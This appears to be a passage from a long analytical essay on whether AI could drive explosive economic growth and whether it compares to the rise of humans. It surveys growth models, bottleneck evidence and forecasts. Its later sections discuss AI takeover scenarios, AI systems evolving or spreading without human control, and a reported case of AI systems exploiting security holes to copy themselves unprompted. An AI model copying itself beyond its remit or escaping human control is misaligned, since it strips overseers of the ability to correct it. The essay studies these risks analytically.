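With C fixed, this is the general growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when r is greater than 1, so AI progress explodes if λ is greater than β.

Suppose λ is 0.75. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce also doubles, which alone would multiply the growth rate by 1.68 (2^0.75). But new ideas also become harder to find. If β is 0.5, this divides the growth rate by 1.41, so the growth rate rises by 19% overall and the next doubling takes only 84% as long. If β is 1, it halves the growth rate, which more than cancels the gain from the larger workforce, and each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before.

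| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10 months | 14 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.5 months | 57 months |
| Ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | 5.2 years | 24.6 years |
| Formula reaches infinity | after 6.3 years | never |

Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take figures from Bloom and colleagues that put λ/β at about 0.32 for total factor productivity in the United States. An explosion in AI efficiency needs a ratio above 1, so if AI research were like research in general, the feedback loop would die out. AI algorithms have improved far faster than the economy's technology as a whole, but the number of researchers and the amount of computing power used to improve them have also grown very fast,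 so we can't infer the ratio from the speed alone.

The calculation also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. In the formula that Tadepalli used for Anthropic, labour has an exponent of 0.55, and computing power for research accounts for the rest. If that computing power stays fixed, 0.55 replaces λ. With β at 0.5, the growth rate still rises, but so slowly that the formula reaches infinity after 29 years instead of 6.3. A modest change in one exponent, well within the uncertainty, therefore produces growth that is hard to distinguish from steady growth instead of a sudden explosion.

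Computing power need not stay fixed, because AI could also design better chips and help build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds, based on judgement, that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops with the best odds are also the slowest, since a company can release new software in a day but takes years to build a chip factory.

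### Why growth may never reach infinity

In an August 2026 paper, Ord shows that the equation makes it look too easy for growth to reach infinity. Because the right-hand side has a power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. If A instead grew at a rate proportional to A times its logarithm, it would still grow faster than exponentially but would stay finite at every date. AI might follow that formula if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers grew.

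A more important problem is that AI improves in rounds. A company trains a model, uses it to help design a successor, and then has to train the successor. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a half-designed model could already work on its own replacement. Suppose A starts at 2 and each round adds A². Over four rounds, A rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. That is extraordinarily fast, but A remains finite after any number of rounds. The continuous equation with the same numbers reaches infinity halfway through the first round.

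A can therefore reach infinity only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. This requires the length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time, to shrink towards zero fast enough. If rounds take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and keep halving, they add up to 24 months. If the nth round takes 12/n months, so that rounds take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3, they also shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit. The first thousand rounds take seven and a half years and the first million take more than fourteen. The size of each improvement hardly matters, because if the rounds shrink fast enough, A can reach infinity by growing by the same small amount each time.

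Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. AI might greatly shorten all of these, but each probably has a minimum length.

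Ord finds it plausible that AI efficiency would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI takes over the research and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds are about as short as they can be, growth would become exponential again, but at a much faster rate. It would finally level off as AI approaches some limit of its hardware, algorithms or training data.

This makes a mathematical singularity much less likely but does little to rule out an upheaval. Growth would be explosive if the world economy only doubled every two years and eight months. If AI made its own development ten times faster, even without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring AI progress that would otherwise have taken a decade.

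Ord's result also makes an explosion harder to recognise from data. If some measure of AI grew by 10%, 20% and then 30% in successive months, it would be accelerating, but we could not tell from those numbers whether it was heading for infinity or a plateau. That depends on how short the rounds can eventually get.

### From better AI to a bigger economy

More efficient AI raises output only if it does useful work. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest step in an automation process that began at least two hundred years ago. Their simplest model divides all work into tasks. Machines do the automated ones and people do the others. If α is the automated share, then in the long run

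growth in output per person = g ÷ (1 − α)

where g is the growth rate of technology. Dividing by 1 − α captures a chain of effects: better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output in machines, and the machines raise output again. If technology improves by 1.25% a year, output per person grows by 2.1% a year when α is 0.4, by 12.5% when it is 0.9 and by 31% when it is 0.96. At α = 1 the formula breaks down, because machines can then do everything, including making more machines.

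Growth was roughly constant for most of the twentieth century, whereas this simple model implies that it should have kept rising, because automation has spread since the industrial revolution. Aghion and his co-authors explain this with an observation by the economist William Baumol. As farms and factories became more productive, their share of the economy shrank, and spending shifted to services whose productivity grew slowly. Growth therefore depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, this dependence can keep growth steady even when machines do almost everything, and can also prevent an explosion when AI automates research.

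The case for explosive growth is strongest if nothing essential is left for people to do. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy argued that AI would then restore the old loop between output and population that Kremer described, with machines in place of people. Erdil and Besiroglu work out when this loop leads to an explosion. Suppose doubling the number of machines, including the computers that run AI, multiplies output by 2^α. If machines can do everything and nothing else is scarce, α is 1. Land, energy or minerals could make it lower. Growth accelerates if

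λ/β + α > 1

The economy-wide loop is much easier to sustain than the software loop, which needs λ/β alone to be above 1. With λ/β at 0.32, the economy-wide loop only needs α to be above 0.68. If α is 0.9, doubling the machines raises output by 87%, and doubling research spending eventually improves technology by 25%. Together they multiply output by 2.3, so doubling what people invest more than doubles what they can invest next time. Growth would therefore accelerate even if ideas got harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured.

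An economy can even grow explosively with no new ideas at all, if AI workers are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would grow by more than 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They put the cost at about $15,000, using 2023 prices for computer chips and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Saving 20% of output would then be enough, which is an ordinary rate by historical standards. But the result is only as good as the estimate of the brain. If an AI worker cost $150,000, the same model would give growth of at most about 6% a year. The $15,000 also covers only computing and electricity, so a machine that replaced a plumber would cost more.

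Robots matter so much in these calculations because an AI that did all the world's thinking but could not build a house would leave α well below 1. The economists Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed models of this kind, found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth on its own, whereas automating research might not.

Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They report that Davidson gave explosive growth a 30% chance, given sufficiently advanced AI. Both estimates depend on growth models holding far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them, so Erdil and Besiroglu advise against much confidence.

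### How one slow task limits everything

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI can do nine of them. Even if AI did that work instantly, the remaining hour would take as long as before, so output would rise only tenfold. If AI did the nine hours' work ten times faster, the job would take 1.9 hours and output would rise 5.3-fold. At a hundred times faster, output would rise 9.2-fold, and further speedups would add very little. But if AI also learned to do nine-tenths of the last hour's work, the limit would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold.

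Even the tenfold gain depends on people moving to the work that is left. If AI writes all the code at a software firm with nine programmers and one tester, the firm can release ten times as much only if the programmers become testers. If they can't, and the tester was already busy all day, the firm releases no more than before.

Real tasks don't always come in such fixed proportions. A firm with very cheap code might build simpler products that need less testing. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0 means tasks must come in fixed proportions, like engines and car bodies. The higher the elasticity, the more an abundance of one task can make up for a shortage of another. The table shows the most that output could rise if 90% of tasks became free and everyone moved to the other 10%.

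| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible rise in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times |
| 0.25 | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 10,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

The history of computing is a reason not to assume a high elasticity. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. He thinks it is distinctly possible that AI will accelerate economic growth, but he expects that "weak links" like those that limited the gains from computing will probably slow the acceleration.

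Even if there is a limit to how large output can get, it could grow explosively before reaching that limit. A tenfold rise over eight years means growth of 33% a year, which is explosive, while the same rise over fifty years means only 4.7% a year. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* makes this argument for automation that happens within about ten years. Such a surge would end as the economy approached its limit, but a tenfold increase in wealth within a decade would be unprecedented.

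The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, halving the share of work that only people can do doubles the maximum output. If that share halved every two years, output could grow by 41% a year, even though human work would limit it the whole time. Bottlenecks would therefore prevent explosive growth only if AI remained unable to do some essential work for a long time.

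### Code and finished software

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because AI has changed it more than any other industry. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study compared the change in output of each developer who started using an AI tool with that of a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

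They studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task and work on it alone. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three.

| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
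| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180% increase in commits led to only a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and his co-authors attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for launch. Their results fit an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. They also found more new apps on most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps did not rise. The new apps may have been worse, or people may not have found them yet.

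This is good evidence that bottlenecks exist even in an industry whose product is purely digital, but weaker evidence about how long they last. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and the newer tools brought the total increase to 30%, so AI is getting past some of the human stages, though much more slowly than it is improving at writing code. Counting releases may miss part of the gain, because a release with three times as many new features still counts as one. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

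### What double-digit growth would require

People who build AI often predict growth far faster than rich countries normally achieve. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought 30% or more was possible within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect the economy to double more than once during the 2030s. Moll and Imas, both economists, think it extremely unlikely that growth will exceed 10% in the next ten to fifteen years.

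Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich would take growth of only 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6%. The table does the same calculation for other rates.

| Growth per year | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times as rich | 1.8 times |
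| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |
| 100% | 33,000 times | 1 billion times |

This is a useful check on casual talk of 30% growth. It doesn't show that such growth is impossible, because people also have poor intuitions about income levels, and a farmer in 1700 would have found today's incomes absurd.

The stronger part of their case is a list of five things that must all happen for growth to reach double digits:

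- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces, instead of on things that still need human labour or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the economy's value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

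Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, and they are "extremely bullish" about AI's future capabilities. But they consider growth of 4–5% a year a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this is not a forecast. That would still be more than twice the recent rate.

The list is persuasive because each of its five items could fail separately, but the items are not independent. If they were, and each had a 70% chance, all five would happen only 17% of the time. The chance would be higher than that because AI good enough to automate research would also be better at automating everything else. Not all five are strictly necessary either. Anthropic's model, for instance, reaches double-digit growth with hardly any help from faster research.

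In August 2026 Moll bet on the outcome with William MacAskill, who had forecast a century of progress in a decade. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill wins if American output per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The comparison is with the earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and two others took MacAskill's side for $25,000 each against a fifth person's $200,000.

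At these odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%, so MacAskill could expect to lose and still think he had made a good bet. The bet also sets a higher threshold for growth than Moll and Imas's article does. If growth reached 12% in 2032, Moll would win the money, but the article would have been wrong.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for estimating how much automation a given growth rate would take. The model, which Anthropic published in September, covers the United States up to the start of 2030. The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

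| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on those tasks | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI use that replaces people rather than assisting them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

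For comparison, Diane Coyle wrote in an article for the Bennett School of Public Policy that broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, bringing it to around 5%. Growth in the substantial scenario would be similar to that at the height of the dot-com boom. The extreme scenario has no peacetime precedent in the United States.

Faster research contributes almost nothing in any of the scenarios. Even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.61% larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and his co-authors explain that physical work still slows research in the model, that new ideas take time to accumulate, and that the model leaves out some of the ways research speeds up automation. The model cannot produce a mathematical singularity under any assumptions, so they think its estimate for research is probably a lower bound.

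Nearly all the growth therefore comes from AI taking over tasks that people do now. In the extreme scenario, AI has taken over about half of all cognitive work by 2030. Growth from this source can't last, because at that pace AI would run out of cognitive tasks to take over within a few years. To keep growing at 15%, the economy would need either robots that do physical work or research that speeds up, and the model includes neither.

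Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the scenarios for general readers, adds that the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption. The model therefore includes self-improvement through its assumption about how capable AI will be in 2030, while the effect on other research stays small. Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. More than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technology.

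Anton Korinek also co-wrote *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which reaches a far more dramatic result. Its model links research in different sectors, so that better software helps people design better chips and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of work in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years.

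*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column about this research, says automating 8% of tasks would double the growth rate and automating 13% would be enough to make growth explode. These figures are low partly because the calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. At that value, enough AI can make up for any shortage of human work, so the bottlenecks in the ten-hour example disappear. Anthropic's model uses 0.5. Davidson and his co-authors say bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. That is true of any bottleneck that keeps shrinking, but it means the forecast depends on an assumed speed of automation.

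### How advocates answer the bottlenecks

On the speed of automation, advocates reply that explosive growth doesn't require anything close to full automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations in which growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating about 50–70%. These simulations allow for bottlenecks, with an elasticity of about 0.6. Their results are fairly close to Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which AI affects 30% of tasks and growth reaches 15%, so the main dispute is over whether that much automation will take five years or fifty.

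Regulation could make it take fifty. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this one of the better objections, but think that stopping explosive growth would require lasting global cooperation, because the rewards for defecting would be huge and training AI keeps getting cheaper. Their argument is convincing for an outright ban on AI, but less so for ordinary rules on medicines, buildings and professional licences, which slow adoption in one country after another without any cooperation. But such rules would come under pressure if a country that dropped them began to grow three times as fast as its neighbours.

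Coyle objects that people will spend their money on whatever AI can't provide. Erdil and Besiroglu think many who make versions of this argument don't take seriously an AI that can flexibly replace people across a wide range of tasks. Someone who wants a human therapist today may be comparing one with a chatbot, not with a machine that is better at therapy in every respect. But people sometimes want the human rather than the service, as when they watch human chess players even though computers play better. Nobody has good evidence about how much people would spend on such things if everything else were nearly free.

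Scarce materials could also limit growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because more efficient factories usually lead people to produce and consume more. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that few critics calculate how much growth physical limits would allow. Under their own condition, growth can accelerate even if land and other fixed inputs keep α as low as 0.7. Fixed inputs could still stop growth eventually, and shortages of energy or chips could slow it for years while people built power stations and factories. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, however, investment delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly.

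In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth published in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu points out that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. Roads, power stations and workforces can evidently expand that fast. But those countries were copying existing technology, and 10% is still far below 30%.

It is harder to say who would buy the output. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, output is a third higher than without AI, but workers' total income is almost unchanged, so nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest this might even help growth, because rich people save more and their savings could pay for more machines. Investment could sustain demand for a while if each new factory bought equipment from the last. But firms build factories because they expect to sell what they make. If most people's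 incomes stood still, governments might have to redistribute some of the gains to keep the expansion going.

A serious cyberattack on banks or power grids could destroy years of gains, though it wouldn't put a ceiling on growth. Anthropic's model leaves out catastrophic risks, so its growth figures don't account for such attacks. Better AI would help both attackers and defenders, and we can't use growth models to work out which side would benefit more.

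### The quantities that would decide it

Most of this disagreement comes down to a few numbers, which people have measured either badly or not at all.

| Quantity | Explosive growth is more likely if | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| λ/β, the return to research effort | it is above 1 for AI software | about 0.32 for the US economy; no reliable figure for AI |
| Generation time | AI can keep shortening it | months for training a model, years for building a chip factory |
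| Elasticity of substitution | it is close to 1 | 0.25 in software; models assume 0.5 to 1 |
| Share of work only people can do | it halves every few years | falling in software, largely unknown elsewhere |
| Cost of an AI worker or robot | it is well below a human wage | very uncertain, especially for physical work |

How fast the share of human work must fall to sustain a given growth rate depends on the elasticity. With fixed proportions, growth of 30% a year requires the human share to halve every two years and eight months. If the elasticity is 0.5, it only has to halve about every five years.

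A similar set of numbers determines how much AI can speed up a particular science. Benjamin Jones (2025) lists the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The list applies to both cancer drugs and software, but the numbers may be very different because only the drugs need clinical trials.

Software should provide the earliest evidence. If bottlenecks are permanent, the number of lines of code will keep rising while releases rise only slowly. If AI learns to review code and launch products reliably, releases should start to catch up. That would require an AI whose judgement firms trust, as writing code ten times faster would make little difference on its own.

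## What would make AI comparable to the rise of humans

Fast growth is only one thing people could mean when they compare AI with the rise of humans. Vinge's 1993 paper did not define the comparison. In a later talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) compared the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence with the printing press, agriculture, fire, the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, and the beginnings of life on Earth. He wrote of the rise of humankind, "Perhaps this is the closest analogy". He also said that the Singularity, in the futurists' sense, was "not at all a sure thing".

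His slides give no reason for the choice, and without one the comparison can't be right or wrong. AI resembles the printing press because it makes knowledge cheaper to copy, and it resembles fire because it is useful and hard to contain. To test the comparison, we have to say in what respect AI would be like the rise of humans. There are four main candidates:

- Growth: the economy, or the pace of invention, speeds up by a similar amount.
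- Inheritance: a new way of storing information and passing it on appears.
- Control: a different kind of being decides what happens on Earth.
- Permanence: nobody can undo the change.

### Growth

By the usual measures, the rise of humans hardly shows up. Kremer estimates that a million years ago the world's population grew by only one person every two or three years. Farming and industry increased growth far more. In Hanson's growth modes, growth sped up about 250 times with farming and 145 times with industry. The jump for farming is smaller in Kremer's figures, where population growth rose about fifteenfold between the period after 10,000 BC and the period after 4000 BC. Explosive growth, at ten times the recent rate, would be an increase close to farming's on Kremer's figures but far smaller than farming's on Hanson's.

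The pace of invention is closer to what Vinge had in mind. Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. A million years is about two billion times as long as an afternoon. But the programmer has inherited thousands of years of mathematics and engineering. For most of human history, people's best designs were stone tools, which are much simpler than an eye or a wing.

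### A new form of inheritance

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight "major transitions" in the history of life, which they defined mainly as changes in how living things store information and pass it on. The list runs from the first replicating molecules to human language. Language lets people pass on much of what they learn during their lives, which genes don't carry. The rise of humans therefore counts as a major transition, but farming and industry don't.

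Meeting this criterion wouldn't show that AI matters as much as humans do. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) stresses that the framework is not a list of especially important innovations. The criterion may also be too easy to meet. *Broadening Ontologization Design* (2025), a paper on data systems, treats digitalization as the latest transition of this kind, which would mean ordinary computers met the criterion before AI did.

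AI skills can be passed on more directly than language allows. A surgeon can describe an operation, but each trainee still needs years to learn it. Anyone who has a trained AI's file can copy everything the AI has learned, exactly and within minutes. So far, though, people mostly decide which copies to make and which to keep.

Szathmáry, with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels, argued in April 2026 that "evolvable AI" could bring a new major transition. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, describes it as a possible "Life 2.0". Evolvable AI would copy itself with variations that later copies inherit. In what they call the breeder scenario, people control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, systems spread without human control, and those that spread best become more common. Such AI could evolve much faster than animals do, because a system could find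 useful code elsewhere and add it to itself. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the danger is further off than this suggests. Natural selection makes creatures selfish when they reproduce on their own, but people choose which AI systems survive and can select for obedience, as they did with domestic animals. He agrees that AI reproducing without supervision could be very dangerous. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that AI systems have already exploited security holes to copy themselves without explicit prompting, though they accept that this is not yet a result of evolution. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which supports early regulation but is not evidence that a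 transition is near.

Many biologists now prefer a stricter definition, under which a transition happens when things that used to reproduce separately become parts of one new individual. Complex cells arose this way when two microbes merged. According to *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity*, language doesn't count under this definition because it did not change the unit on which natural selection acts. The rise of humans might therefore not qualify as a transition, even though AI could.

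In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes how humans and AI might merge in this sense. He imagines a society that gives each child an AI derived from the ones its parents used. Families would then pass on AIs as well as genes, and natural selection could favour combinations that do well together. That would take many human generations, so it could hardly happen this century. Companies might merge with AI sooner. If a firm kept its routines and knowledge in an AI, it could copy that AI into new firms, and competition would favour the firms that produced the most successful descendants.

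Rainey calls the analysis speculative, but it includes a useful warning that humans might not be in charge after a merger with AI. When the two microbes merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes and now supplies energy. Humans would have started the merger with AI, but nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that they would have the regulating role.

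### Control and permanence

A shift of control from people to machines would best fit Vinge's comparison of AI to the rise of humans. Vinge wrote in 1993 that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. People decide whether to cut down a forest, and the chimpanzees that live there have no say. Farming and industry gave some people enormous power over others, but humans still made the decisions.

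AI meets this criterion only if people can no longer overrule it on things they care about. A navigation app chooses a driver's route but does not meet the criterion, because the driver can ignore it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, distinguishes an AI takeover from a human one, in which whoever controls superintelligence seizes power. A dictator with an army of obedient robots would be a disaster for everyone else but would not meet the criterion, because a human would still decide what happened.

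Permanence does less to set the rise of humans apart. Chimpanzees can't undo it, but farming is also very hard to reverse, because the world had only about 4 million people when farming began and foraging could not feed today's 8 billion. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* notes that simpler organisms live on beside more complex ones after a major transition. Similarly, people could survive, and even live well, after permanently losing control of the planet.

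| Criterion | Rise of humans | Farming | Industry | AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | Hardly any at first | Yes | Yes | Not clearly |
| New form of inheritance | Yes, through language | No | No | Partly, since learned skills can be copied exactly |
| New decision-makers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hard to reverse | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far | Too early to tell |

On this reading, an AI that raised growth to 30% a year and changed nothing else would be comparable to a larger industrial revolution rather than to the rise of humans.

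### From apes to humans

The best-known argument that AI could take control starts from how little separates people from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky made it in a 2008 debate with Hanson, and developed it further in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. It has five steps:

1. Animals learn, but what they learn is mostly lost when they die. Their skills are also narrow. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but a beaver can't work out how to build a hive.
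2. Human brains can design almost anything, and language lets people build on earlier work.
3. The biological change behind this was modest. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', and better ways of processing information probably account for most of the remaining difference.
4. Evolution did not need exponentially more time for each further gain in intelligence.
5. People have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains. AI could improve its own equivalent of a brain, so its progress should be much faster than ours.

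By "fast", Yudkowsky meant weeks or hours, as the review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* records.

For the fourth step, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites the energy use of the human brain, which is about 20% of the body's total. If extra intelligence had stopped being worth the energy it required, evolution would have used each gain in efficiency to shrink the brain and save energy. Brains grew instead, which is the opposite of Coyle's lighting example, where people spent less on light as it got cheaper.

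The evidence is weaker for recent evolution. Yudkowsky accepts that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so the selection pressure for larger brains had probably eased. The fifth step also assumes that engineers, or AIs, would find improvements about as steadily as evolution did. Computer chip development is a closer precedent for that work than evolution is, and research effort on chips had to rise 18-fold to keep progress at the same rate.

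### Brains or culture

Hanson doubted that better brains explained so much. In his June 2008 reply, *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, he pointed out that Yudkowsky's theory predicts the biggest rises in growth at the start of natural selection and of human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson's own growth modes fit this badly, because farming brought a huge rise thousands of years before writing. Yudkowsky had already objected to graphing growth over time. He wanted to compare the power of whatever does the designing with the quality of the resulting designs. Nobody has measured either quantity across history, though the comparison may be right in principle.

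In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, Hanson argued instead that early humans pulled away from chimpanzees because useful genes can't easily cross from one species to another. Inventions do spread among people, through imitation and communication, so whoever has a new idea first never gets very far ahead. If AIs copied each other's improvements in the same way, no single AI would get far ahead of the others.

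Yudkowsky answered that a human can't simply install a better brain. This seems right, and it matters more for control than whether one AI or many would lead. If AIs shared their improvements and people couldn't use them, there might be no dominant AI, but humans would still fall behind AIs as a group.

Research on human evolution has moved towards Hanson's emphasis on culture. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* reports that the leading explanations of human success used to be individual intelligence, imagination and creativity, but newer ones are social. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich stresses culture that accumulates over generations, and the zoologist Mark Moffett stresses cooperation in large groups of strangers. Hanson later concluded that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation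 with Robin Hanson*. He said that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his view.

Several facts support the cultural explanation. Tasmanians lacked tools that the equally human mainland Australians had. People today have much the same brains as the first farmers, so everything from writing to the Moon landing happened without a better brain. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, adds that early humans could presumably have learnt modern mathematics if someone had taught them. But chimpanzees have long lived alongside human culture, and none has learnt algebra. Both the brain and the culture seem to be necessary, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. What makes humans unique is still an open question, according to *Communication for collaborative computation*.

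If culture caused most of the human leap, the leap may have been a one-time gain. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he had found the argument from apes fairly compelling until he thought about the details. He attributed part of the leap to a sharp cultural shift and didn't expect a similar shift when people train AIs. Yudkowsky replied that AI has advantages of its own, because people can run more and more of it but can't enlarge human brains or join them together.

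A simplified version of one of Yudkowsky's examples illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a group's power is its size multiplied by the share of their knowledge that its members pass on.

| Group | Share passed on | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million apes | 0% | 0 |
| 1,000 early humans | 1% | 10 |
| 100 million people | 1% | 1 million |
| 1,000 AIs | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million AIs | 100% | 100 million |

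In an illustration with invented numbers, apes share none of their knowledge, humans share 1%, and AIs share all of it. A thousand humans would be more powerful than any number of apes, because the step from no sharing to 1% matters more than population size. A thousand AIs would still be less powerful than 100 million people, but AIs are easy to copy, and 100 million of them would be a hundred times as powerful as the same number of people. So even if culture was a one-time gain, AI could overtake people through better sharing and larger numbers. This change would probably be slower than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky describes, because someone has to build the computers to run all those AIs.

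### One criterion without the others

AI could take control without much economic growth. Armies, courts and company boards could come to rely on AI because it makes better decisions than people, until nobody could overrule it. If clinical trials still took years and people still spent most of their money on human services, the economy might grow by 2.5% a year, as Cowen expects, and an economist looking only at output would see nothing unusual.

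Growth could also explode while people stayed in charge. AI and robots might do nearly all the work and double output every two or three years, while elected governments set the rules and could switch the machines off. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring a century of progress in a decade even if it reliably did what people wanted. They warn of hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, for example about who owns resources in space, and these could be permanent even if humans made all of them.

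Evidence about one criterion is therefore of little use in judging another. The bet between Moll and MacAskill will test a forecast about growth, but its outcome won't show whether people are losing control. A new form of inheritance could also arise without people losing control, if they remain the breeders.

### A change that people might not notice

The rise of humans took hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody could have recognised it early on. The two characters in "Surprised by Brains" have watched life evolve but have never seen an intelligent species. The Skeptic sees apes chipping handaxes and notes that brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without transforming anything. The Believer forecasts that brains might one day design a machine with a thousand parts in only ten years. The forecast sounds wild, but it badly underestimates what people can do.

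Yudkowsky picked the one case in which the Skeptic was wrong. The same doubts about the brains of dolphins, crows and every other animal would have been justified. He conceded that the comparison was a surface analogy, writing, "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended". He meant it to show that a change can sound absurd in advance and still happen.

In a 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a "soft takeoff" lasting years from a "hard takeoff" lasting perhaps less than 100 hours. Even a soft takeoff of ten years would be tens of thousands of times faster than the rise of humans, so the two events can be comparable only in their results. Vinge added that people might disagree about exactly when a soft takeoff began and ended. Rainey similarly argues that mergers with AI could be hard to recognise because AI first appears as a tool.

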